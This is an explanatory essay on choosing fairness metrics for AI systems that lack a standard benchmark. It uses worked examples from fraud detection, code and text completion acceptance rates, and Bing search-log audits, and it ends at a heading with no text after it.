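# Choosing fairness metrics for AI systems that have no standard benchmark

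## Comparing performance across groups, and what a missing standard leaves open

Fairness evaluation checks whether an AI system works equally well for different groups of people, such as older and younger users or speakers of different dialects. Its basic tool is the *disaggregated evaluation*, which reports a system's performance separately for each group. A difference in performance between groups is a *performance disparity*. The alternative is an *aggregate metric*, one number for all users or cases together, which can hide large disparities. If one user in twenty belongs to a group for which the system fails half the time, those failures add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

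Researchers have used disaggregated evaluations to find disparities in face analysis, healthcare and speech recognition. In the Gender Shades project, researchers tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that performance differed with gender and skin tone. More recently, researchers have studied the language models behind chatbots. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected conversations with 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and the UK, across 22 demographic groups. A model's rank could differ substantially between age groups, so a developer who had asked only younger people could easily have ended up with a ranking that older people did not share.

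### The decisions behind an evaluation

Most of the work in comparing performance across groups comes before the comparison itself. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) took product teams at three technology companies through the design of such a comparison, called a disaggregated evaluation. Each team had to decide what good performance meant, which metric would measure it, where and for what purpose people would use the system, which groups to compare, what data the comparison needed, and how to judge the result.

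A team first describes good performance in ordinary words. The team behind a fraud detector might say that it should catch most fraud and leave honest customers alone. Then the team picks a *metric*, a rule for turning successes and failures into a number. Some teams already use metrics, so Madaio and colleagues asked what those metrics might miss, especially the aspects of performance most likely to differ between groups. The choice of metric can determine whether a difference shows up at all. In a study by Petrova and colleagues, 65% of participants' comparisons between models on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner. A metric that mostly produces ties needs far more data to detect a difference.

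To choose groups, a team first identifies the people the system could affect. Madaio and colleagues use the term *direct stakeholders* for everyone who uses a system and everyone whom somebody else's use of it could directly affect, by choice or not. For a fraud detector, the paying customer may be the company that runs a money-transfer platform, while the direct stakeholders include the people whose transfers it blocks. The team then picks the groups of stakeholders most at risk, for example people under 18, from 18 to 65, and over 65. In its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) also asks its product teams to include groups that combine several factors. This is sensible because a system can fail older women while looking acceptable for women overall and older people overall.

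Evaluators of language models often put a signal of the user's identity into the prompt and watch how the response changes. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found that different signals for the same group produced only partly overlapping changes. The size and even the direction of the gap between two groups varied with the signal. An evaluation that uses one signal therefore measures the model's response to that signal, so a claim about the group needs several signals.

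The data must contain enough cases from each group, with labels for group membership and, for a system like a fraud detector, the correct answer. If a group has only ten true cases of fraud, for example, one more miss lowers the share that the system finds by ten percentage points. The data should also reflect the variety within each group and record other conditions that affect performance, such as the lighting in a photograph. Some of the teams that Madaio and colleagues worked with got stuck at this step because their companies' privacy rules restricted the collection of the demographic data that the comparison required.

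The value of an evaluation also depends on who does it and when. Outside evaluators have less reason to favor the system, so their results are more credible. But they may know little about how it works, and unless the developer gives them early access, they can test it only after release, when it may already have done harm. The development team can test earlier, but it does so under pressure to ship.

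### Worse service, unequal allocation, demeaning output

Equal performance is only part of what people mean by fairness. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide that accompanies an open-source toolkit, separates several types of harm. A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it withholds nothing from either. An *allocation harm* occurs when a system extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information, as in hiring, school admissions or lending. *Representational harm* is the usual name for output that stereotypes, demeans or erases a group.

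Worse service can harm people more than the term suggests. According to *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), they put in extra effort to get the same result, lose some or all of the benefit, and may feel alienated by a system that does not acknowledge who they are. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) traces such disparities to choices developers made with particular imagined users in mind.

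A performance metric mostly addresses quality-of-service harm and can completely miss harms from allocation, stereotyping and demeaning output. A lending model may be equally accurate for two groups and still approve one of them far more often, and a chatbot can answer a question correctly while insulting the asker's ethnic group. Microsoft's 2022 standard sets different requirements for each type of harm. For quality of service, teams must name their metrics, a maximum gap between groups and any minimum level that every group should reach. For allocation in areas such as finance, employment and housing, they must set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource. For stereotyping and demeaning output, the standard requires a plan and an evaluation but no numerical target.

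The boundaries are less clear in practice. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) distinguishes worse service from allocation harm partly by timing, since worse service is often an immediate result of the system's output, while an allocation harm may come a step later. A fraud detector can cause both. If it holds up an honest customer's transfer for an hour, that customer has had worse service. If the bank then closes the account because of repeated flags, the customer has also lost access to a financial service, and a metric that counts wrong flags does not record that loss.

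Teams rely on performance metrics largely because they are feasible. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that tests of equal performance are easier to create than measurements of real-world outcomes, and that one might expect performance gaps to lead to harm later. That expectation is reasonable, but a team that relies on it is using performance as a *proxy*, something easy to record that stands in for what the team wants to know.

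### Four basic metrics from one fraud detector

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 transactions, of which 50 are fraudulent. It flags 60, and 40 of those flags are right. It therefore wrongly flags 20 legitimate transactions, misses 10 fraudulent ones, and correctly leaves the other 930 unflagged.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
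| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four common metrics come out of this table:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the system got right: (40 + 930) / 1,000 = 97%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that the system rightly flagged: 40 / 60 = 67%. Medical papers often call it positive predictive value.
- *Recall* is the share of true cases that the system found: 40 / 50 = 80%. Other names are sensitivity and true positive rate.
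- The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flagged: 20 / 950 = 2.1%. It equals one minus the specificity.

Honest transactions are so common here that a detector which never flagged anything would score 95%, so the 97% is less impressive than it looks. The 20 wrong flags make up a third of all flags, which matters to the investigator who has to check them. They affect about one in 48 honest transactions, which is closer to the risk an honest customer runs. Fraud victims care about recall, since precision and the false positive rate don't count the 10 missed frauds.

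These figures depend not only on the model but also on a threshold the team chooses. Detectors of this kind typically give each transaction a score and flag those that score above the threshold. A lower threshold catches at least as much fraud and stops at least as many honest transactions.

### Stating a gap as a difference and as a ratio

Once a team has a figure for each group, it has to choose how to compare them. If a system's error rate is 0.01 for one group and 0.10 for another, the difference is 0.09, or nine extra errors per hundred cases, and the ratio is ten. Either measure alone can mislead. Error rates of 0.41 and 0.50 also differ by 0.09, but the higher rate is only about 1.2 times the lower. Rates of 0.0001 and 0.001 also have a ratio of ten, but they differ by less than one error per thousand cases.

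Ratios also have the weakness of changing when one counts successes instead of failures. The system with error rates of 0.01 and 0.10 has accuracies of 0.99 and 0.90. The difference between the groups is 0.09 either way, but the ratio falls from 10 to 1.1.

Microsoft's standard lets teams set their maximum gap in absolute or relative terms, and the choice can determine whether a system passes. The 0.01 and 0.10 pair would pass a limit of 0.10 on the difference, but it would fail a rule that no group may have more than twice the error rate of another, because one rate is ten times the other. Teams can report both measures without extra effort. They still need a minimum performance level, since a system that fails 40% of the time for every group would pass both limits.

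A team should interpret a performance gap between groups cautiously. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. Suppose a model is given each patient's exact risk of an illness and predicts the more likely outcome. It predicts no illness for patients with a 5% risk and for patients with a 40% risk, and is wrong for 5% of the first and 40% of the second. The model will therefore be less accurate for a group with a larger share of 40%-risk patients, and nobody could improve it without new information. Equal accuracy would be unusual here, and might mean that the model was doing worse than it could for the lower-risk group.

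They advise teams to keep the disaggregated evaluation, but also to state their assumptions about why the groups differ and then reweight the data to compare similar cases. Biased data are harder to deal with. If a fraud dataset contains only transactions that somebody chose to investigate, and investigators scrutinized one group more closely, the comparison may be invalid unless the team knows how that selection worked. A gap is still harmful whatever its cause, because patients in the higher-risk group receive more wrong predictions. But the cause affects the remedy. When retraining the model on the same data would achieve nothing, the team may need better information about those patients or a different use for the prediction.

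### What a team lacks without a benchmark

To compare systems from different developers, a field needs a *benchmark* as well as a metric. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets, together with a metric, that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. For example, recall is a metric, and it would form part of a benchmark if every maker of fraud detectors measured it on the same public collection of labelled transactions. In face recognition, few developers reported results on the same images until the FERET programme, which began in 1993, produced a common database of faces. The US standards institute NIST later wrote that before then there had been no way to make informed comparisons among their algorithms.

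Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks and found recurring complaints about poorly documented data, developers who game the scores, and tests that do not measure what they are named for. Benchmark scores are also usually aggregates. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes this point about the public leaderboards that rank language models, where a single score can obscure differences between demographic groups. Having a standard benchmark therefore does not prove that a system is fair, and a team that has one must still break down its results by group.

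Some fields have a familiar metric to start from, such as word error rate in speech recognition, but most of the teams that Madaio and colleagues interviewed had no standard metric. Most basically, such a team lacks an agreed definition of success. A text-prediction tool, which offers the next few words as someone types, might succeed by saving keystrokes, by offering what the writer meant to say, or by never suggesting anything offensive. It may do well for a group by one of these definitions and badly by another. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), a study of 26 practitioners across 23 countries, concludes that teams need to agree with their stakeholders on definitions of fairness and on metrics that fit those definitions.

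The team also has no known acceptable level of performance. It has to decide, for example, whether a recall of 80% is good, or whether a false positive rate twice as high for one group is tolerable. Microsoft's 2022 standard requires teams to write down such limits but supplies no numbers for them. This is understandable in a document that covers everything from speech recognition to lending, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the teams that have to ship a product.

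Without a standard benchmark, a team may also lack results from comparable systems. Microsoft's quality-of-service goal applies to differences that the company "can remedy by building the system differently". A rival system with a smaller gap on the same data would be good evidence that a remedy exists. Without that comparison, a team that finds a disparity cannot easily tell whether its own product is at fault or every such product has the same difficulty. Microsoft has since reworked its standard, and it argues in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that nobody can meaningfully assess progress if every organisation measures AI risks differently. It is helping the industry group MLCommons build shared tests, including one for how well chatbots perform across languages.

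## What acceptance and engagement rates measure, and how they mislead about fairness

A team without a benchmark usually still has usage logs. Software that offers suggestions can record, for every user and at almost no cost, each suggestion it shows and what the user does next. Teams use these logs to compute *usage metrics*, which measure what people do with a system, such as accepting, clicking, staying or returning. For tools that complete text or code, the usual choice is the *acceptance rate*, the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Equal acceptance rates across groups don't establish that the system serves those groups equally well, because the rate depends on people's habits as well as on the quality of the suggestions.

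### From a pause in typing to a kept suggestion

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) analyzed four weeks of logs from 2,047 users of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as programmers type. For the average user, the software registered about 13,100 moments when a suggestion might be appropriate, for instance because the cursor was not in the middle of a word. It showed 1,872 suggestions, and the user accepted 504. Ten minutes after being accepted, 382 were still mostly intact, including 241 that were completely unchanged.

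The acceptance rate is 504 / 1,872, or 27%. It leaves out the 11,200 moments when no suggestion appeared, so a tool could offer one group far fewer suggestions without changing that group's rate. It also leaves out everything that happened after the user accepted.

Both numbers in an acceptance rate, the suggestions accepted and the suggestions shown, depend on how researchers count them. Suggestions typically appear as grey text after the cursor, and a fast typist may type past them. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024), a study of a code completion tool inside Meta, counted a suggestion as shown only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) counted every suggestion, and its 65 writers accepted 12.3% of the 12,015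 that appeared. Of the suggestions they did not accept, 69% disappeared within half a second. Leaving those out would have made the acceptance rate about two and a half times as high.

Unaccepted suggestions are also hard to interpret. The writers pressed the escape key for only 0.6% of the suggestions they did not take, and typed past the rest. Nobody can tell from a log like this whether a writer disliked a suggestion or never read it.

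Accepting a suggestion usually means pressing the tab key, but Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, a study of programming students, that a student may also type out the suggestion by hand, or press tab and then immediately edit or delete the result. They counted typing it out as acceptance, and editing or deleting as rejection. By this definition, their 55 students accepted an average of 18.4 suggestions each. The students took and then edited another 17.7 each, so counting every tab press would have roughly doubled the rate.

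How much accepted AI output people keep in the longer run varies with the kind of work. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed code completions that more than 1,100 developers had accepted, and found that the developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. Davalos and Zhang (2026) compared code with prose in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*. Writers kept 93% of the characters that an AI tool had inserted, but only 14% of accepted code suggestions survived intact. The contrast is large, though the figures are not strictly comparable because one counts characters and the other whole suggestions. One explanation Davalos and Zhang offer is that code has to run, which exposes its faults, while a mediocre sentence can stay in place. If so, a kept suggestion is weaker evidence of quality in a text-prediction tool than in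 a code tool.

### Equal acceptance, unequal service

Suppose that each suggestion from a text-prediction tool is either good, meaning that it offers what the writer meant to say, or bad. A group's acceptance rate is then the sum of two parts:

acceptance rate = (share of good suggestions × chance of accepting a good one) + (share of bad suggestions × chance of accepting a bad one)

Suppose two groups each see 1,000 suggestions. In Group A, 30% of the suggestions are good, and the group accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. In Group B, only 20% are good, and the group also accepts 80% of the good ones but 18.75% of the bad ones.

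| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 300 | 200 |
| Good suggestions accepted | 240 | 160 |
| Bad suggestions | 700 | 800 |
| Bad suggestions accepted | 70 | 150 |
| All suggestions accepted | 310 | 310 |
| Acceptance rate | 31% | 31% |

The acceptance rates are identical, yet the tool serves group B worse. B gets a third fewer good suggestions than A. Nearly half of the suggestions B accepts are bad, compared with 23% for A, and B's members must either fix them or put up with them.

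One group might accept more bad suggestions than another for ordinary reasons. For someone with a motor impairment, fixing a poor suggestion may take less effort than typing the sentence. Someone writing in a second language may be less sure that a suggestion is wrong. Others accept suggestions without checking them. Hutchison and colleagues tested this by giving students the same task and tool and planting misleading suggestions, such as one that lowered a counter when the program needed to raise it. Students with higher tab-acceptance rates accepted far more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73), and their programs did no better in tests (a correlation of -0.10). Some of the first correlation is automatic, since each accepted error also raises the student's acceptance rate. Even so, a high acceptance rate in this class was a better sign of uncritical use than of helpful suggestions.

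The arithmetic also shows what a team would need to know. Write *r* for the acceptance rate, *g* for the share of good suggestions, and *a* and *b* for the chances of accepting a good and a bad one. Then *r* = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*, which rearranges to

*g* = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For group B this gives (0.31 − 0.1875) / (0.80 − 0.1875) = 0.20, which is correct. But an ordinary log contains only *r*. If a team assumed that B accepts bad suggestions at the same rate as A, it would use 0.10 instead of 0.1875, get 0.30, and wrongly report that both groups receive equally good suggestions.

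Acceptance rates can just as easily differ between groups that get equally good suggestions. A hypothetical group C gets 30% good suggestions, like A, but consists of fast typists who often finish the phrase before reading the suggestion. If they accept 60% of good suggestions and 5% of bad ones, their rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 21.5%. A team would see a gap of 9.5 percentage points between A and C and might spend months trying to improve C's suggestions, which are already as good as A's.

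Habit seems to affect which suggestions people accept. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analyzed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company had accepted or rejected. Developers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions over the previous week tended to accept more. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a developer may accept more when the tool suits their work, and length and similarity are crude measures of quality. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the most important factor is whether a suggestion matches what the developer intends, which they could not measure from their logs.

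Other usage metrics also mix quality with behavior. People may spend a long time on something because it is useful or because it is confusing, a familiar problem with clicks and reading time in web search. Return rates and average satisfaction can rise because the people a system failed have stopped using it. In Hutchison and colleagues' study, students who looked at suggestions for longer fell for somewhat fewer planted errors but also passed slightly fewer tests. Neither correlation was strong, and a team could not have used them to decide whether longer or shorter pauses were better.

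### Indian and American writers with the same tool

Agarwal and colleagues provide direct evidence on how acceptance rates change when a tool suits one group better than another. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the US who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English: three about a favorite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the rest wrote unaided.

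The tool's suggestions were mostly Western. Its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. In the celebrity task, its first suggestion was never the person an Indian participant wrote about.

| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance rate per text | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
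| Texts with at least one modified suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

(Both acceptance rates exceed the overall 12.3% because they average the rates of individual texts. A text with few suggestions counts as much as one with many.)

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the tool served Indian writers less well, although acceptance alone would suggest the opposite. They divided each writer's speed, in words per second, by the number of suggestions the writer accepted, and the result was significantly lower for the Indian writers. In their interpretation, the Indian writers had to accept more suggestions, and fix them more often, to get a similar benefit.

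That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The Indian writers cut their time by 35% and the Americans by 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), so the experiment did not show that the Indians saved less time overall. The result per suggestion covers only texts with up to seven acceptances, because few Americans accepted more. It also uses each writer's total speed instead of the improvement over writing unaided. The Indian writers were slower without AI too, so they could score lower per suggestion even if each suggestion saved them as much time.

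The evidence for a difference in modifications is even weaker. Agarwal and colleagues tested the difference on 100 random resamples of their data, which makes a small difference look far more certain than it is. With 144 Indian and 116 American texts, a gap of four percentage points could easily arise by chance. Writers who accept more suggestions also have more opportunities to modify at least one.

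Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the Indian writers may have relied on the tool more than was useful, which would lower the average benefit per suggestion even if the suggestions were equally good. They also mention earlier research in which non-native speakers found such suggestions more appealing than native speakers did, so some of the extra acceptance may reflect real usefulness. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. But the Indian writers accepted more suggestions from a tool that fitted their culture less well, with no clear advantage in time saved, so a higher acceptance rate is poor evidence of better service.

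Harmful suggestions can even raise an acceptance rate. With AI suggestions, the Indian and American texts became more alike, and the Indian texts moved toward the American style more than the reverse. Indians who wrote about Diwali unaided often described its religious context and rituals, while those who had suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Sushi was the favorite food in three Indian texts written with AI and in none written without it. Three texts are weak evidence, but if the suggestions did change what these people wrote, each suggestion about sushi that they accepted raised the acceptance rate.

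### The case for acceptance rates

Acceptance rates are convenient, but a better reason to use them is that they correlated with how much programmers said Copilot helped them. Ziegler and colleagues asked Copilot users how far they agreed with 12 statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", averaged the answers, and compared them with a long list of usage measures. The acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the average score, at 0.24. The researchers were surprised that measures of whether the code lasted had lower correlations. The share of shown suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of 0.17, and the share of *accepted* suggestions still unchanged by then had none. Their explanation is that a programmer may value a rough template that needs changes more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

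This is a good argument against treating every edited suggestion as a failure. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the answers, and the survey measured how productive people felt, which can differ from how productive they were. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when they were actually about 20% slower.

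A correlation across all users does not show that the same acceptance rate means the same benefit in two groups. Ziegler and colleagues themselves warned that trying to raise the rate could favor the most common programming languages and locations, and that underrepresented groups might get worse results. They proposed breaking the figures down by group and holding back changes that raise the overall rate but make things worse for some users. That would help, but it would miss the disparity between groups A and B, which both have a rate of 31%. One text-prediction team went further and objected that usage is not success at all.

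Acceptance rates are more useful for following one group over time. Group A accepts 80% of good suggestions and 10% of bad ones. If those habits stay the same, ten more good suggestions in every hundred raise its acceptance rate by seven percentage points. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the metric for a similar purpose, comparing small changes in the underlying model. But a change in the length or appearance of suggestions could also change the group's habits, which would make the comparison unreliable.

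### What newer metrics repair

Meta's 750-millisecond rule removes suggestions that nobody had time to read from the count of suggestions shown. Those suggestions would otherwise lower the acceptance rate for fast typists like group C. The rule does not affect bad suggestions that people accept.

A metric called the *strong acceptance rate* deals with some of those. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, developed it for a tool that writes instructions for automating IT systems. A suggestion counts only if it meets four conditions:

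1. The user accepts it.
2. The user does not delete it afterwards.
3. The user edits less than half of it.
4. The user leaves its critical part alone, in this case the name of the module that determines what the instruction does.

Users accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 65.9%. They then deleted 18% of the accepted suggestions, heavily edited another 7%, and made lighter edits that changed the module name in a few hundred more. Excluding all of these, the strong acceptance rate was 49.1% of all suggestions. Both rates cover only the 3,910 of 10,696 users who came back on a second day.

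Whether the strong acceptance rate reveals a disparity depends on what people do with bad suggestions after accepting them. If everyone in groups A and B deleted or rewrote theirs, only the accepted good suggestions would count, and the rate would show the gap, at 24% for A and 16% for B. But if A's members correct their bad suggestions while B's members leave theirs in place, because they don't notice the fault or because editing is too much effort, A scores 24% and B scores 31%. The worse-served group then gets the higher score. This is a serious risk for text prediction, given how much AI text the writers in Davalos and Zhang's data kept.

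The strong acceptance rate can also count suggestions that were fine as failures. Sahoo and colleagues looked at 1,710 accepted suggestions in which the user had changed the module name. In 346 of them, the user had only replaced the full name with a shorter name for the same module. Such edits would lower the rate for a group with its own naming or spelling conventions. The lower rate may be a false alarm or reflect a real burden on the group, depending on how the team defines good performance.

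Another approach is to measure how much of the finished work comes from the tool. De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains use the *ratio of completed code* as their main metric, which is the number of characters the tool inserted divided by all the characters written. Ziegler and colleagues had pointed out that a tool's developer could raise the acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves in turn. A user who wanted the whole suggestion would accept twice, while one who did not would still reject only once. The ratio of completed code avoids this weakness because splitting a suggestion does not change the number of characters inserted.

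The ratio of completed code can also show when a tool gets a high acceptance rate by offering fewer suggestions. De Moor and colleagues tested a filter that hides suggestions the user will probably reject. Depending on the programming language, acceptance rates were 33% to 48% higher for users with the filter than for users without it. The ratio of completed code was 10% to 14% lower, although these decreases were not statistically significant with 157 to 278 users per language. A filter that hid more suggestions from one group could therefore raise that group's acceptance rate while giving it less help. The two measures also ranked Python and Rust differently at Meta, where developers accepted 22% of suggestions in Python and 17% in Rust, but the tool wrote 8% of the Python code and 9% of the Rust code.

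However, a larger share of AI text does not necessarily help the writer more. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 53% of the Indian writers' text and 42% of the Americans' came from the tool, so the Indians would have scored higher on this metric, as they did on acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from 2025, combines length with persistence by counting "accepted and retained characters". A new model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. This measure accounts for both halved suggestions and later deletions, but bad text that someone keeps still counts as a success.

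Coding agents, which write whole sections of a program on request, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports a survival rate, the share of agent-written code that users include when they save a version of their project. The rate was 59.4% overall and 65.0% in sessions where users left the coding to the agent. The agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the users may have checked less of it.

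None of these metrics measures whether a suggestion was good. Hutchison and colleagues planted errors in their study, so they knew that those suggestions were misleading. The share of planted errors that each group accepts would give an estimate of *b*, the chance of accepting a bad suggestion, which ordinary logs don't provide. But few companies could justify planting errors in a product that people rely on, and a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than the tool's own mistakes.

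## Correcting usage logs for differences in how groups behave

Even without planting errors, a company can analyze its usage logs to try to separate the quality of its service from the habits of its users. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) developed three methods for doing this and applied them to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. As far as they knew, all earlier audits had assumed that auditors could directly observe how well a system worked. Their methods explained much of the apparent gap between younger and older users. The researchers could not tell whether the rest came from satisfaction or from habit, so a team that wants to know has to ask people.

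### When 30 seconds means different things

Search companies often count a click as successful if the user then spends more than 30 seconds on the page. Suppose a company chose that threshold by studying younger users. An older person who reads more slowly might take more than 30 seconds to discover that a page is useless, and the click would be logged as a success. The metric would overstate how satisfied older users are.

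Groups also search for different things. Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a search engine that does a bad job of ranking pages about retirement planning. This flaw mostly affects older users and barely shows in the overall average. Looking only at retirement searches does not solve this because someone starting a career and someone about to retire may type the same words and want different pages.

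For the Bing audit, the researchers took two weeks of logs from February 2016, from people in the US who searched in English on a desktop or laptop. After cleaning, they had 32 million *search impressions* (results pages, each shown to one user) from 4 million people. Users had stated their age and gender when they registered. The researchers also predicted both from each person's searches, and dropped everyone whose prediction disagreed with the registration. This removes false ages, but it may also remove people whose searches are unusual for their age, and a search engine may serve those people badly.

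The audit used four metrics as proxies for satisfaction:

- *Graded utility* is a model's estimate of satisfaction, on four levels, from the outcome of a search and the effort it took.
- *Reformulation rate* is the share of queries that the user follows with a reworded query. Lower is better.
- *Page click count* is the number of clicks on the results page.
- *Successful click count* is the number of clicks that lead to more than 30 seconds on a page.

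Older users had better scores than younger users on all four metrics. But they also tended to make easier searches, with 30% making navigational queries (searches for a particular website), compared with 13% of younger users. Men and women had nearly identical scores. That alone doesn't show that they were equally satisfied, because a difference in habits can cancel out a real difference in satisfaction, as it did for the two groups with an acceptance rate of 31%.

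### Matching nearly identical searches

The simplest of the three methods, *context matching*, compares people who did almost the same thing. The researchers filtered the logs in four steps:

1. They kept only navigational queries, because their purpose is relatively clear.
2. They kept only queries with at least ten impressions from each demographic group.
3. For each query, they found the result on which the most searches ended with a successful click. They dropped every search that did not end with a successful click on that result.
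4. They kept only searches that had produced the same results page, up to the first eight results.

This left 1.2 million impressions, about 4% of the original number, from 617,000 people. The differences between age groups were much smaller, and men and women again had about the same scores. Mehrotra and colleagues reasoned that if Bing were systematically underserving younger users, the original gap would have reappeared in the matched searches.

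This reasoning has a serious weakness because step 3 discards the failures that a fairness audit is meant to find. Suppose younger and older users each make 1,000 searches for the same site, and 700 of the younger users' searches and 900 of the older users' end with a successful click on the usual result. Matching compares only those 700 and 900 searches, which may look exactly alike. It leaves out the 300 failed searches by younger users and the 100 by older users, which show that younger users failed three times as often. Step 3 also relies on the 30-second threshold, so it can count a slow reader's failed search as a success and exclude a fast reader who found the answer in 20 seconds.

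Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their filters favored popular queries, which search engines handle well. They consider this reasonable when such queries make up most searches, but in their own audit the matched searches were a small minority. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) warns that matching may hide a real inequity if it occurs in searches without a match. It adds that a gap still matters when harder queries explain it, and that engineers then know which queries to work on. Matching is therefore more useful for finding the cause of a gap than for showing that no gap exists.

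A team could keep the failures by matching only on the query and the results page, which are fixed before the user responds, but it would then know less about what each person wanted. Outside search, even this matching can be difficult, since two people rarely write the same sentence. A text-prediction team would at least need to compare suggestions from the same stage of a text, because acceptance can change as people write. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, writers accepted 9.2% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 15.9% in the last third.

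### Modeling the difficulty of a query

Mehrotra and colleagues' second method includes all kinds of searches and adjusts for their difficulty with a statistical model. Its main equation says, in words:

expected metric value = baseline + slope × difficulty of the query

Every combination of age group, gender and topic has its own baseline and slope. The baseline is the expected value for the easiest queries, and the slope is how fast the value changes as queries get harder. (For three of the metrics, the equation applies to a mathematical transformation of the value, such as its logarithm.)

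The model is *multilevel* because a second equation builds each baseline and slope from an overall average, plus adjustments for age, gender, topic and the specific combination. The researchers assumed in advance that most adjustments are close to zero. The estimates for a combination with few searches therefore stay near the average unless its data clearly support different values. To compare age groups, they held gender, topic and difficulty constant and looked at how the predicted value changed with age.

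The model was fitted to 1.4 million randomly chosen impressions. Gender made little difference. Age affected all four metrics, which were slightly better for older users. The age gap in successful clicks was wider on difficult queries.

Some of this gap may come from how the researchers measured difficulty. They ranked each group's queries by graded utility, then averaged each query's position across the rankings. But the logs contained only two impressions per distinct query on average, so many queries must have appeared in just one group's ranking. Such a query from the middle of the younger users' ranking gets the same difficulty score as one from the middle of the older users' ranking, even if younger people's searches are generally harder. The model's estimate of the effect of age could then include differences that come from the mix of queries.

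Controlling for topic can also hide a real gap. Suppose a search engine handles homework questions badly, and mostly young people ask them. Within each topic the age groups might do equally well, so a model that controls for topic would show no gap, although younger people get worse service overall. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) describe how controlling for too few factors, or for irrelevant ones, can skew tests for discrimination. They use records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York to show that standard tests can mislead. A team that adjusts its logs should therefore report the gap before and after each adjustment.

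### Judging which of two people was better satisfied

The third method estimates the difference in satisfaction directly. The researchers took pairs of searches in which people from different demographic groups had entered the same query, and judged which person was better satisfied. They applied these rules in order:

1. If only one person reworded the query, the other was better satisfied.
2. If graded utility, which runs from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.4, the person with the higher value was better satisfied.
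3. If the numbers of successful clicks differed by more than two, the person with more was better satisfied.
4. If one person was ahead by more than 0.2 in graded utility and by more than one successful click, that person was better satisfied.
5. Otherwise, they made no judgement.

The researchers set the thresholds conservatively, accepting that they would miss many real differences in satisfaction so that the ones they found would probably be genuine. They used the second method to estimate the largest difference that demographic habits could produce in a metric, then multiplied it by 2.5. For graded utility, the estimate was 0.16, so the threshold was 0.4.

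They used these judgements to estimate the probability that a person from one age group was more satisfied than a person from another. The older person was slightly more likely to be the more satisfied of the two, and this likelihood rose with the age gap, but every probability was close to 50%. Gender again had little effect.

The first rule is less cautious than the others because it has no threshold. If younger people reword queries more readily, perhaps because they like to explore, the rule counts them as less satisfied each time. Even a large advantage in graded utility cannot change that result, since the rule comes first.

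### An age gap with two explanations

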